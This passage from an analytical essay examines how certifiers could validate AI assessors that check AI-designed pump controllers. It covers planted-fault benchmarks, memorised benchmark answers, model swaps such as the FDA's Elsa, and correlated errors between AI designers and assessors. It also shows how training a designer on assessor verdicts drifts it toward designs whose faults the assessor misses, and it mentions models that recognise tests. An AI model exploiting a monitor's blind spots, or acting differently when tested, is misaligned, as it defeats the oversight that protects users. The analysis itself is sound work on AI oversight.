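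*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested systems on 174 changes with one known defect each, and the best systems found about a third of the defects. Those systems used older models, which may explain part of the gap. The commercial tool Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of the defects, although the judges rated 78% of its comments useful. An engineer who read those comments every day might easily conclude that the tool was a good reviewer.

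The lowest miss rates come from Mahmud's hardware test, which had 114 pairs of one faulty and one correct module. Eleven of the 12 models passed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Gemini 3.8 Flash passed no faulty modules and rejected 13% of the correct ones, though with only 114 trials its true miss rate could still be as high as about 2.6%. GPT-4.1 passed 1.8% of the faulty modules and rejected 58.8% of the correct ones. At those rates, a certifier assessing 900 sound and 100 faulty controllers would have to examine 627 rejected controllers, 529 of them sound. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports the same tendency to reject correct code in ordinary software, and that more elaborate instructions can strengthen it.

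Scientific papers are closer to the long documents that certifiers read. In an early experiment by Liu and Shah, described in *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), language models found the planted error in 7 of 13 papers. *FLAWS* (2025) used 713 planted errors that undermined a paper's main claims, and the best model, GPT-5, located 39.1% of them when allowed ten guesses. Newer systems do better, though *ProReviewer* (2026) still reports low rates. It tested AI reviewers on 115 papers from an existing collection, each with one planted error, and the best result, by a small model, was only 27%.

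Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in 10 psychology papers. The models found nearly all of his first set, so he made harder ones, partly by deleting information. The best system then found 71 and the worst 30. Every system missed the same seven errors, all of them omissions, such as a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures. This matters for certification because a requirement nobody implemented, or a hazard nobody listed, is also an omission.

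The table gives the share of known faults that the best and worst systems in each test missed.

| Test | Material | Best system missed | Worst system missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmud | 114 faulty hardware modules | 0% | 26% | 2% to 59% of correct modules |
| Yang and colleagues | 1,000 changes to public code | 28% | 67% | Not measured |
| Pereira and colleagues | 174 changes to public code | 66% | Over 91% | Not measured |
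| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 errors in astrophysics papers | 29% | 99% | 1% to 9% of comments, leaving out two small models |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 errors in machine learning papers | 19% | 98% | 4% to 23% of comments, leaving out the same two |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | Errors in 24 papers from eight fields | 28% | 88% | Not measured |
| Litvak | 100 errors in psychology papers | 29% | 70% | Not measured |
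| *From Prose to Properties* | 553 faults in research claims | 38% | 42% | None on 19 sound items |

Mahmud's miss rates are so much lower partly because his task was easier. Each model received a single module with its specification and had to say whether the two agreed. In most of the other tests, the AI reviewer had a long document or a large program and had to decide what to look at. A certifier's AI assessor usually has to do the same, so miss rates of 20% to 40% are a more realistic starting point than 3%.

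The false alarm figures aren't all comparable either. Mahmud measured how often a model rejected correct modules, which is the rate a certifier needs. Zubeldia and colleagues measured the share of comments on untouched papers that were clearly wrong. A reviewer with a low share of wrong comments may still make at least one on every paper, and so never clear any. *From Prose to Properties* found no false alarms on 19 sound items, which is compatible with a false alarm rate of almost 15%.

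Instructions can matter as much as the model. Zubeldia and colleagues gave the same AI agent, with the same tools, either a one-sentence request for a referee's report or long, detailed instructions. On the astrophysics papers, it found 28.8% of the errors with the short request and 61.0% with the long instructions. Mahmud raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 70% to 86% by having it trace the logic and give its reasons before its verdict. A miss rate therefore applies only to the model with the instructions and tools used in the test, and a certifier that rewrites the instructions has to repeat the test.

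Most of these teams also used AI models to decide whether a reviewer had found the planted fault, which brings the regress of trust into the scoring. This is easier than reviewing, because the judge is told what the fault is, but it still needs checking. Yang and colleagues compared 40 decisions by their AI judges with their own and found almost perfect agreement. Pereira and colleagues had three expert developers label 60 comments by type, and the main AI judge matched the majority label on 71.7% of them. Zubeldia and colleagues had a person check the detections for a single paper. A certifier with 200 seeded faults could have engineers score all the results by hand in a few days, which would keep AI out of this step.

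Few tests use the engineering documents that certifiers receive. One of the closest, *Deterministic Integrity Gates for LLM-Assisted Clinical Manuscript Preparation* (2026), planted 27 defects in the files behind a medical manuscript. A general-purpose language model found 11 of them, but with so few defects its true detection rate could be anywhere from 22% to 61%. Several of the defects it missed were in the analysis code or the reference file, which it had not been given. A safety case is also spread over many files, so a certifier has to plant faults in all of them, including the ones its AI assessor never opens.

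## What does a good test score leave unproven?

Suppose the certifier plants faults in every kind of file, and its AI assessor misses 10 of 200. That 5% miss rate applies to one version of the assessor, tested on faults and scored against an answer key that people chose and wrote. Pump users depend on the miss rate for next year's faulty controllers, which can be several times higher. Planting more faults narrows the statistical interval around the measured rate but does not remove the difference between the two rates.

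### Planted faults and natural ones

*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (Just, Jalali and colleagues, 2014) is the best-known defence of mutants. They collected 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source programs, and made 230,000 mutants of the corrected code. For each fault, they compared the tests that existed before anyone noticed it with the same tests plus one that exposed it. For 73% of the faults, the added test also killed at least one mutant that the older tests had missed. Sets of tests that killed more mutants also tended to find more real faults.

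Better rules for making mutants could have covered another 10% of the faults. The remaining 17% matched no mutant, mostly because the programmer had used the wrong algorithm. For example, a pump controller might calculate flow with a formula valid only for water. Swapping one operator in a correct program would not produce that fault. Just and colleagues also graded tests rather than reviewers. A correlation helps a certifier rank two assessors, but it does not show that an assessor that misses 5% of mutants will miss 5% of real faults.

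Mahmud compared how well AI reviewers caught real bugs and mutants in the same 42 hardware designs. Together, his 12 models missed 28 of 504 real bugs written by AI (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 mutants (1.8%). He suggests that the AI-written bugs are harder to spot because they sit in code generated to look right, whereas a mutant changes one visible symbol. If the certifier measured its 5% miss rate on mutants and the same ratio held, about 15 of every 100 faulty controllers would get through. The ratio is rough because it is based on 37 misses and on bugs from one family of code-writing models.

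A test score can also understate the ability to detect real faults. Andrews (2005) found that mutants were similar to real faults, but faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. The real faults came from a single program.

Engineers who inspect metal face this problem because they often practise on notches cut with electric sparks instead of natural cracks, which are hard to obtain. *Study of the Effects of EDM Notch Width* (Nakagawa, Yang and colleagues, 2009) cites a rule of thumb that, in tests using electric currents induced in the metal (eddy currents), a fatigue crack can give only 60% of the signal of a notch of similar size. An instrument set to sound an alarm at 70% of the notch's signal would miss such a crack. Real cracks are tight and may have oxidised inside, whereas a notch is at least about 0.3 mm wide, according to *Generation of POD curves in the absence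 of service-induced cracked components*. One team therefore grew its own fatigue cracks at 650°C, as *POD of NDT Techniques Using High Temperature Oxidized Fatigue Cracks* describes. *NDT Comparison of In-service Cracks, Manufactured Cracks and EDM Notches* (Piotrowski and Bode, 2006) used cracks from a retired Boeing 727.

Software researchers have similar remedies. *BugPilot* (2025) reports that bugs AI agents introduce by accident while adding features to a program have a more natural mix of types than bugs planted on purpose. *SWE-at-Scale* (2026) describes a method that learns to create bugs by running real fixes in reverse.

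People often can't tell synthetic bugs from real ones. In *SWE-Synth* (2025), 11 experienced programmers labelled bugs as real or synthetic and were right 55% of the time. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) likewise found no evidence that experts could reliably tell them apart. But these people judged one bug at a time, and a set of individually plausible bugs can still lack the kinds that AI assessors miss most.

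The closest equivalent to growing a crack is to have current AI designers write a few hundred controllers, run them all in the laboratory, and keep the ones that fail. This gives the certifier real AI faults, though only those the laboratory can expose.

### Faults the assessor has already read about

Most of Mahmud's designs come from a public collection, and the models did better on those than on newer ones. The models may have seen the answers in training, but the newer designs were also longer, which could explain the difference.

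The evidence is clearer for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source Python programs that AI developers used to compare their models. A model receives a problem report and the old code, and passes if its fix satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and gave its reasons in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The company had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns about each problem. All three could reproduce some original fixes or problem texts. Google's model recited one fix, including its line numbers, when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. The questioning proves that the models remembered some answers, but not how much this raised their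 scores.

Suppose a certifier tests an AI assessor on 200 faults, 100 of which come from published recalls and public test suites. The assessor recognises all of those but finds only 80 of the 100 new ones. The certifier measures a miss rate of 10%, while the rate on unfamiliar designs is 20%. Scoring old and new faults separately would show the difference.

Certifiers can also spoil a secret test themselves by tuning their AI reviewer on it. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, tested AI reviewers on security flaws from Airbnb's own records. They automatically improved the reviewer's instructions by examining its failures, after which GPT-5.5 found 57% of the flaws in the code changes that introduced them. They warn that such instructions can fit the test cases too closely unless testers hold other cases back,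 a concern they saw in their own work.

Chance alone can make a test score look better than it should. Suppose a certifier tries ten sets of instructions on the same 200 faults, and all ten have a true miss rate of 10%. If their errors are independent, the best of them will on average appear to miss about 7%. The certifier picks that one and publishes its score, but on a fresh set of faults it would still miss about 10% on average.

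### When the model underneath changes

According to Axios' *FDA launches agencywide AI tool* (2025), the FDA's assistant Elsa first ran in Amazon's cloud for government data. It used Claude, a model made by Anthropic. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Elsa switched models in March, according to Wagner's *FDA's AI Tool Can Now Review Your Submission in Six Minutes*. The new model was Google's Gemini, and by May the FDA described Elsa as running in Google's cloud.

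Elsa retrieves passages from the FDA's documents and gives them to the model with prepared instructions. *Elsa's AI Model Migration* (Chew and Yang, 2026) explains that Elsa's builders had tuned each step to Claude, and argues that a new model therefore requires new tuning and validation. Chew and Yang found little public information about how Deloitte, the contractor, would test the result. They advise companies that file applications with the FDA, so they have reason to emphasize the risks, but the technical point is sound.

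A validation of Elsa on Claude would therefore provide little information about Elsa's miss rate on Gemini. Even models from one company differ a good deal. In Mahmud's test, Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 1.8% of the correct modules, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 rejected 11.4%. Rankings also vary by task. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri found that GPT-5.5 did best at reviewing individual code changes, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best at searching a whole program for an existing flaw.

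Two versions of an assessor with the same miss rate may also miss different faults. Suppose the old version missed 10 of 200 faults, all of them wrong units, so engineers learned to catch them by checking units by hand. The new version also misses 10, but these are requirements that the controller never carries out, which nobody checks for by hand. The assessor's miss rate is still 5%, but the share of faults that gets past both the assessor and the engineers has risen from zero to 5%.

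The old validation's seeded faults, answer key and scoring procedure can still be used, and comparing old and new results fault by fault shows what has changed. But some of the faults may no longer be a fair test. An FDA official told Regulatory Focus (2025) that the version of Elsa running on Claude had public data only up to April 2024. A recall from later that year was a fair test for that version, but it could be in a newer model's training data.

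A certifier can also switch models in the middle of a review. Chew and Yang point out that the FDA might use both the old and new models on one application and end up with conflicting analyses in its records. If a certifier records the AI assessor's version on every file, it at least knows which approvals to reopen when a version turns out to be poor.

### Designers that learn what passes

Developers can run an AI assessor too. Suppose the pump manufacturer has a copy of the certifier's tool, checks its 1,000 controllers with it and submits only the 815 that pass. The certifier's assessor will then pass nearly all of them again, because its errors tend to repeat. When Mahmud ran three models five times, 93 to 94% of modules received the same verdict every time. The 5 faulty controllers among the 815 are the ones this assessor misses, so it will miss close to 100% of the faulty designs it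 receives. Customers are no worse off than before, but the certifier's check adds almost nothing.

Training does more damage. Suppose an AI designer writes controllers in two styles. In the compact style, all the pressure logic sits in one file, 10% of the controllers are faulty, and the assessor misses 5% of the faulty ones. In the scattered style, the logic is spread over several files, 15% are faulty, and the assessor misses 60%. It rejects 10% of sound controllers in either style. With *p* again as the faulty share, *m* as the miss rate and *a* as the false alarm rate, a design passes with probability

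(1 − *p*)(1 − *a*) + *pm*.

The compact style passes 81.5% of the time and the scattered style 85.5%. The scattered style is worse but passes more often, because a design with a missed fault earns the same reward as a sound one. Suppose 1% of the designer's designs are scattered at first, and each round of training makes a style more common in proportion to how often it passes.

| Rounds of training | Scattered designs | Designs that pass | Miss rate in use | Faulty share of passes |
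|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 81.5% | 6% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 10% | 81.9% | 13% | 1.6% |
| 100 | 55% | 83.7% | 41% | 6.2% |
| 200 | 99% | 85.5% | 60% | 10.5% |

The manufacturer sees its pass rate improve. The certifier still measures a miss rate of 5% if all its seeded faults are in compact code. Nobody has tried to deceive anyone, and the designer needs to know only the assessor's verdicts.

The numbers are invented, and the effect depends on the assessor missing a larger share of faults in one style than in another. If it missed the same share in both, training on its verdicts would favour the style with fewer faults. Searching through many candidates, as the wind turbine project did, works like training in this respect.

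There seems to be no direct evidence from certification yet, but research on AI-written code gives some idea of the faults that testing can miss. *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026) describes an experiment that discarded the trivial faults in such code and kept the hardest. Even tests that researchers had corrected, using inputs known to trigger the faults, detected at most about 30% of those that remained.

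A certifier can't control how developers train their AI designers, but it can require developers to disclose how many candidates they generated and which AI tools they used to choose among them. It can also keep its own assessor's model and instructions confidential.

### Errors in the answer key

People have to judge which tests are faulty, and even careful reviewers can get this wrong. Three engineers had independently reviewed each problem in SWE-bench Verified before its release. In its 2026 audit, OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that one of its models had not solved consistently. This audit alone found serious defects in 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems. Most often, the tests required a detail that the problem report never mentioned, such as the name of a new function, and so rejected correct fixes.

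OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement and later audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation.

For a certifier, tests that accept faulty work are more dangerous than tests that reject correct work, which make a model look worse than it is. Some SWE-bench Pro tests check so little that an incomplete fix passes. The human engineers judged this to be the main defect in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% in OpenAI's AI-assisted review.

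An answer key with this kind of mistake can favour the worse of two assessors. Suppose 20 of the 200 controllers that the certifier labelled sound have a timing fault that its laboratory tests never trigger. One assessor detects the fault and rejects all 20, so its false alarm rate is recorded as 10%. Another misses the fault, and its rate is recorded as 0%. If they do equally well on the planted faults, the certifier will choose the second.

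A test's answer key can miss real flaws. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) planted security flaws in GitHub code that it assumed had none, and concedes that its scoring penalised models for finding any that were already there. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) used 150 errors planted in 30 documents, and likewise warns that its answer key does not list every defect in them.

It may also be unclear what counts as a fault. Mahmud found that models often reject correct modules because they invent requirements, such as a limit on delay, that the specification doesn't contain. In his test, these rejections are false alarms. But if the pump's specification omits blocked outlets, an assessor that insists on a response to them has found a dangerous gap in the specification. The certifier has to decide whether the assessor should judge a design against its specification or against what is safe, because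 the same results can give different miss rates under the two standards.

Part of the remedy is to confirm each label by running a check. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (2026) accepted a label only after mechanical checks or a human ruling. People should also review cases where the assessor and the answer key agree. OpenAI's first audit covered only problems that a model had often failed, so it could find few flaws that inflated scores.

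### What a defensible test programme would contain

A single validation before launch is not enough, because faults, models and designers keep changing. A certifier needs a standing validation programme built around a private collection of faults from its own recalls, field reports and laboratory failures. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri show how to build such a collection. They began with reports from outside researchers, hired testers and Airbnb's own engineers, and checked that each flaw was present just before the fix and absent just after.

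The two tests had only 40 and 49 cases. The best result on the second was 69%, with a 95% interval from 56% to 81%. Most certifiers would collect even fewer cases and would do better to pool them through an organiser of proficiency tests. Incidents also reveal only the faults that somebody noticed. Airbnb's records contained too many flaws of one type because of how people had found them. The certifier should therefore add faults from controllers that current AI designers wrote and the laboratory rejected, use mutants to make up the numbers, and report a miss rate for each source.

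To keep the collection secret, the certifier would use one part to improve the assessor's instructions and keep the rest for testing. Its contract would have to stop the model's provider from training on the files, and it would replace faults as they become public. Running the altered designs in the ordinary queue would make it harder for staff, or a model that can recognise tests, to treat them differently.

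The certifier would repeat the test on the reserved faults whenever the model, its instructions or its search tools change, before the new version reviews a real application. If a provider updates its model without notice, the certifier cannot know when to retest, so it should insist on a fixed version.

Even this programme would miss the drift towards scattered designs, because it uses only past faults. To catch the drift, the certifier would have to order full laboratory tests on a random sample of the controllers that the AI assessor passed. After 100 rounds of training in the example above, a sample of 60 would have about a 98% chance of including at least one faulty controller.

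## Do AI designers and AI assessors make the same mistakes?

A manufacturer that trains an AI designer on an assessor's verdicts steers the designer towards that assessor's blind spots. An AI designer and an AI assessor may also share blind spots even without any contact. Engineers faced a similar problem in the 1980s, when they tried to make software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program. In this method, called N-version programming, a computer runs all the versions and accepts the majority output. If each version fails on one input in a thousand and the failures are unrelated, any two versions fail together on only one input in a million.

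Some engineers wanted to test software by running two separately written versions of a program on a very large number of inputs and treating the output as correct whenever the two agreed. They would then not have to work out the right answers separately. A certifier that approves a controller because an AI assessor found nothing wrong with the AI designer's work makes the same assumption, that two separate sources will rarely go wrong in the same place.

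### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor missile by checking 15 conditions, such as whether a set of points fits inside a circle of a given radius. After each program had passed 200 random tests, the researchers ran all 27 on the same million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a 28th program that they had already tested heavily.

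Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on each of 1,255 inputs. If the programs had failed independently, their individual failure rates would have produced only about 126 such inputs. On two of the inputs, eight programs failed.

About half of the faults appeared in more than one program, and all the shared faults the researchers had examined occurred at both universities. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. The students also gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

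Supporters of N-version programming criticized the experiment, and the two researchers answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. Their original paper acknowledged that they had tested only one small application, that most of the programmers had little work experience, and that several versions could still be more reliable than one. But they concluded that nobody should calculate the reliability of such a system as if its versions failed independently, and that the use of N-version programming where a failure could endanger lives should wait for further evidence.

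### Why separate teams fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A theoretical basis for the analysis of multiversion software*, explained why programs written by separate teams can fail on the same inputs even if the teams have no contact. Some inputs are harder than others. For flight control software, for example, landing in turbulent wind shear is harder than flying level in calm air (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000, *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*). If one program has failed on an unknown input, the input was probably a hard one, so a second program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

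Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods and may therefore find different inputs hard. Littlewood and colleagues then applied the same reasoning to two ways of finding faults in a single program. The reasoning applies equally well to an AI designer that introduces faults and an AI assessor that looks for them.

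Each controller a customer orders is a task. For task *i*, let *d*(*i*) be the probability that the AI designer makes a serious fault, and *m*(*i*) the probability that the AI assessor misses it. Suppose that, for any given task, the assessor's errors are independent of the designer's. Then the probability that the designer makes a fault and the assessor misses it is *d*(*i*) × *m*(*i*), and the overall probability is the average of these products across all tasks.

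The covariance of *d* and *m* measures whether they tend to be high on the same tasks. Write D and M for their averages. For each task, take the amount by which *d*(*i*) exceeds D and multiply it by the amount by which *m*(*i*) exceeds M. The covariance is the average of these products. Multiplying out the brackets gives

Cov(*d*, *m*) = average of (*d* − D)(*m* − M) = average of *dm* − DM,

so that

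probability that a fault is made and missed = DM + Cov(*d*, *m*).

The first term is the product of the two average rates, which is what the calculation for the thousand pump controllers used. The covariance is zero if either the designer's fault rate or the assessor's miss rate is the same on every task. It is positive if the assessor is more likely to miss faults on the tasks where the designer is more likely to make them, and negative if the assessor is less likely to miss them there.

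### The thousand pump controllers again

Suppose 50 of the 1,000 tasks are hard, perhaps because the pump has to restart against pressure while a sensor is still warming up. The AI designer still produces 100 faulty controllers, and the assessor still misses 5% of faults on average, but neither spreads its errors evenly across the tasks.

| | Hard tasks | Ordinary tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
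| Number of tasks | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Faulty controllers | 30 | 70 | 100 |
| Probability that the designer errs | 60% | 7.4% | 10% |
| Probability that the assessor misses a fault | 80% | 1% | 5% |
| Faulty controllers that pass | 24 | 0.7 | 24.7 |

If the certifier seeds faults evenly across the tasks, it measures a miss rate of 5% and expects 5 faulty controllers to pass, but about 25 do. In the formula, the product of the averages accounts for 5 of these, and the covariance, about 0.02, accounts for the other 20. The certifier also passes 810 sound controllers, as before, so 3% of the 835 it approves are faulty instead of 0.6%.

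The test correctly measured that the assessor misses 5% of faults when they are spread evenly over the tasks. But 30% of this designer's faults are in 5% of the tasks, and the assessor misses 25% of all the designer's faults.

Testing the assessor on this designer's controllers that failed in the laboratory would reveal the difference. If it passes 25 of 100, the 95% interval for its miss rate is about 17% to 35%, which rules out 5%.

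According to Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001), in *Modelling software design diversity*, engineers usually read the rules for aircraft flight controls as allowing a catastrophic failure about once in a billion hours. In the NASA paper *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that at such levels no experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. So a certifier of flight controls couldn't use experiments to justify assuming that an AI designer and an AI assessor fail independently.

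### What language models get wrong together

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to 69 combinations of five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages. Of these attempts, 48 passed the same kind of 200-case entry test. Across a million inputs, 27 of the 48 programs never failed. Two or more of the other 21 failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if their failures were independent.

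The most frequent mistake involved two of the 15 conditions, which require the smallest circle that contains three points. Many programs instead computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. A certifier relying on an AI assessor that made the same mistake would miss the error.

Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, tested whether the pattern holds beyond one problem. Twelve models, from small open ones to GPT-4.1-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, solved 224 contest-style programming problems in five languages. For each pair of programs, the team compared the number of tests both failed with the number expected by chance. On ordinary tests, 66% of pairs failed together significantly more often than chance predicts. On tests at the edges of the allowed inputs, such as the largest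 permitted size, the figure rose to 72%. The second result is worse for a certifier because safety problems often appear in such extreme conditions.

The same tendency appears on a much larger scale with knowledge questions. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Across 71 models on one public leaderboard, they did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing among the wrong options. Across 349 models on another leaderboard, whose questions mostly had ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

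Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models improve, using a stricter measure. Raw agreement is misleading because two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions. Their measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the models' accuracies, counts two different wrong answers as disagreement, and accounts for each model's confidence.

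Nogueira and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their stronger models had failures less like those of other models. Part of the difference may come from how they measured similarity. A program that fails one test in ten can't score as very similar to one that fails five, even if its one failure is among those five, so a strong model will look distinctive when compared with weak ones. The code results are too limited to overturn the trend in the question-answering studies, and a certifier should not assume that better models will make less similar mistakes.

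A forecasting study reports the largest correlation, though this is weaker evidence than it appears. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of "yes" on 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. A model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters in earlier work.

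But both models' errors depend on the outcome, so they would be partly correlated even if the models had nothing in common. If two forecasters predicted coin tosses by scattering their guesses independently around 50%, typically 20 percentage points away from it, their errors, defined this way, would have a correlation of 0.86. The human figure probably comes from a different kind of task, because people forecasting the same yes-or-no events would share the outcome too. Better evidence of a common fault is that all three models overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

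### Two objections

Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice questions, which may exaggerate how similar the models' mistakes are. Question writers usually include one tempting wrong answer, and two models that fall for it look more alike than they are. An AI designer doesn't choose from a short list of answers. The code studies largely answer this objection, because those models wrote whole programs and still failed on the same inputs. Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and the models' departures from a human rating were strongly correlated. That result is less convincing because the human ratings are subjective, and any oddity in them counts as an error for every model.

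The second objection, that making a mistake is different from failing to notice it, is harder to answer. Many people who would forget the 180-degree case themselves would notice it was missing from a colleague's code, because checking a solution is often easier than finding one. If AI assessors are like this, two models could make highly correlated errors as designers, and one could still assess the other's work well.

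Kim and colleagues tested models as judges by using one model's answers as the answer key for all the others. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated models more accurate than itself. But these judges could only compare an answer with their own. An assessor that redoes the calculation would behave like that, but one that reads the designer's reasoning and looks for a gap might not.

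Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers to difficult questions in 14 subjects as right or wrong, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher marks to models that resembled them. Qwen2.5-72B, for instance, judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B right 67% of the time, although the smaller model scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the questions and the Llama model scored 51%. Across the judges, the correlation between a model's mark and its similarity to the judge averaged 0.84. After the team controlled for each model's actual accuracy, a correlation of between 0.35 and 0.65 remained, depending on the judge.

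Earlier studies cited by Goel and colleagues found that AI judges favour their own output, and many evaluators responded by using a different model as the judge. The new result means that this is not enough if the two models answer in similar ways. It leaves open whether the higher marks for similar models come from passing more wrong answers, which would raise the miss rate, or from rejecting fewer right ones, which would not.

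Tests of AI code review also leave the question open. OpenAI's work on CriticGPT showed that ordinary ChatGPT could find many bugs in code that ChatGPT had written, but contractors had planted those bugs. A model may catch bugs that people inserted into its code and still miss the kinds of mistakes it tends to make itself. In Mahmud's hardware test, the AI reviewers missed AI-written bugs about three times as often as mechanically generated mutants. Shared blind spots could explain this gap, but the AI-written bugs may also have been harder for anyone to find, including people.

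None of these studies measures the covariance between the faults one AI system makes on engineering tasks and the faults another misses, which a certifier needs. But they make it unreasonable to start by assuming that this covariance is zero.

### Which differences help

If AI designers and assessors make the same mistakes because of what they share, the obvious remedy is to make the assessor as different as possible from the designer. It could use another company's model, different training data, another method or another specification. The evidence for these remedies is very uneven.

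Nogueira and colleagues come closest to a controlled comparison. They combined five programs for the same problem by majority vote and calculated the actual improvement as a share of the improvement expected if the programs erred independently. They did this for sets of programs that were alike in one respect and for mixed sets.

| What the programs share or vary | Same for all five | Mixed |
|---|---|---|
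| Model | 24% | 44% |
| Programming language | 37% | 44% |
| Style of instruction | 42% | 44% |

Changing the model does the most to reduce shared mistakes, while changing the instructions does very little. A certifier therefore gains very little by running the designer's own model with a prompt telling it to be sceptical. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) similarly concluded that small differences in human programmers' working environments would do little to prevent correlated failures. Even using different models gives less than half the benefit expected from full independence.

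Choosing an assessor that differs from the designer also doesn't make up for the assessor being weak. The sets built from a single model solved 94% of problems, while the mixed sets solved 91%. This is probably because weak models less often produced five programs good enough to enter the comparison, so the single-model sets came disproportionately from strong models. Replacing a good assessor that resembles the designer with a poor one that differs from it may therefore make the assessment worse.

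Other studies find a smaller benefit from using another vendor's model. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, 65% of pairs of failing programs written with the same coding tool failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of pairs written with different tools. Kim and colleagues estimate that sharing a company raises two models' agreement on wrong answers by only 2 to 7 percentage points, on top of average rates of 60% and 42%. They also found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although neither company had publicly stated any connection between the two. Using different vendors doesn't establish that two models have different origins, so a certifier would have to ask each vendor what its model was built from.

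Training the assessor on different data from the designer ought to help, because models that learned from the same text will have learned the same mistakes. Nobody in these studies deliberately varied the training data, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Spiro gives one reason to expect little benefit. Before ChatGPT existed, human forecasters on Metaculus made errors of similar size in the same subject areas as the models do now, with a correlation of 0.87. If models inherit errors from what people have written, models trained on different parts of that writing will still share many of those errors. But the correlation covers only five subject areas, so it could easily be due to chance.

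The theory is most favourable to assessing a design with a different method. Littlewood and colleagues proved that applying one procedure twice leaves at least as many faults as independence would predict, because whatever the first pass missed is probably hard for that procedure to find. Two different procedures can leave fewer faults than independence would predict if one is strong where the other is weak. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes, in its account of the related models for separately written programs, that using the same method for both programs is the worst case, even if the covariance between two different methods isn't negative.

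Suppose the certifier adds a second check to catch the 25 faulty pump controllers that got through. If the check is another AI assessor that, like the first, misses 80% of faults in hard tasks and 1% in ordinary ones, 19 of the 25 still pass, even if its misses on a given task are unrelated to the first assessor's. If the check is a crude bench test that misses 30% of faults of every kind, 7 pass. The bench test removes three times as many of the remaining faults, although the AI assessor would look six times better in a trial with evenly seeded faults, where it misses 5% and the bench test misses 30%.

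A proof checker is another such method, and its strengths depend on mathematics rather than on a model's training data. Any different method also adds false alarms, which the certifier has to weigh against the faults the method removes.

**A separate specification.** If the designer and the assessor both work from a specification that omits blocked outlets, they will both accept a controller that is dangerous when an outlet is blocked. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier project in which engineers wrote two independent specifications in a formal language, checked them against each other mathematically, and repaired the faults before anyone wrote code. In another project, one person wrote the specifications in three different languages, so only the notation was independent. An AI system that rewords the designer's specification would give the same false assurance.

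Separate specifications only remove the faults that a specification causes. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults in their experiment came from their specification, which they had already corrected after an earlier trial. Ron and colleagues traced some failures to an ambiguous rule for comparing angles. In their summary, they blame the specification for most of the errors, but the errors they describe in the code are mainly wrong geometry, and a second specification would have required the same circle.

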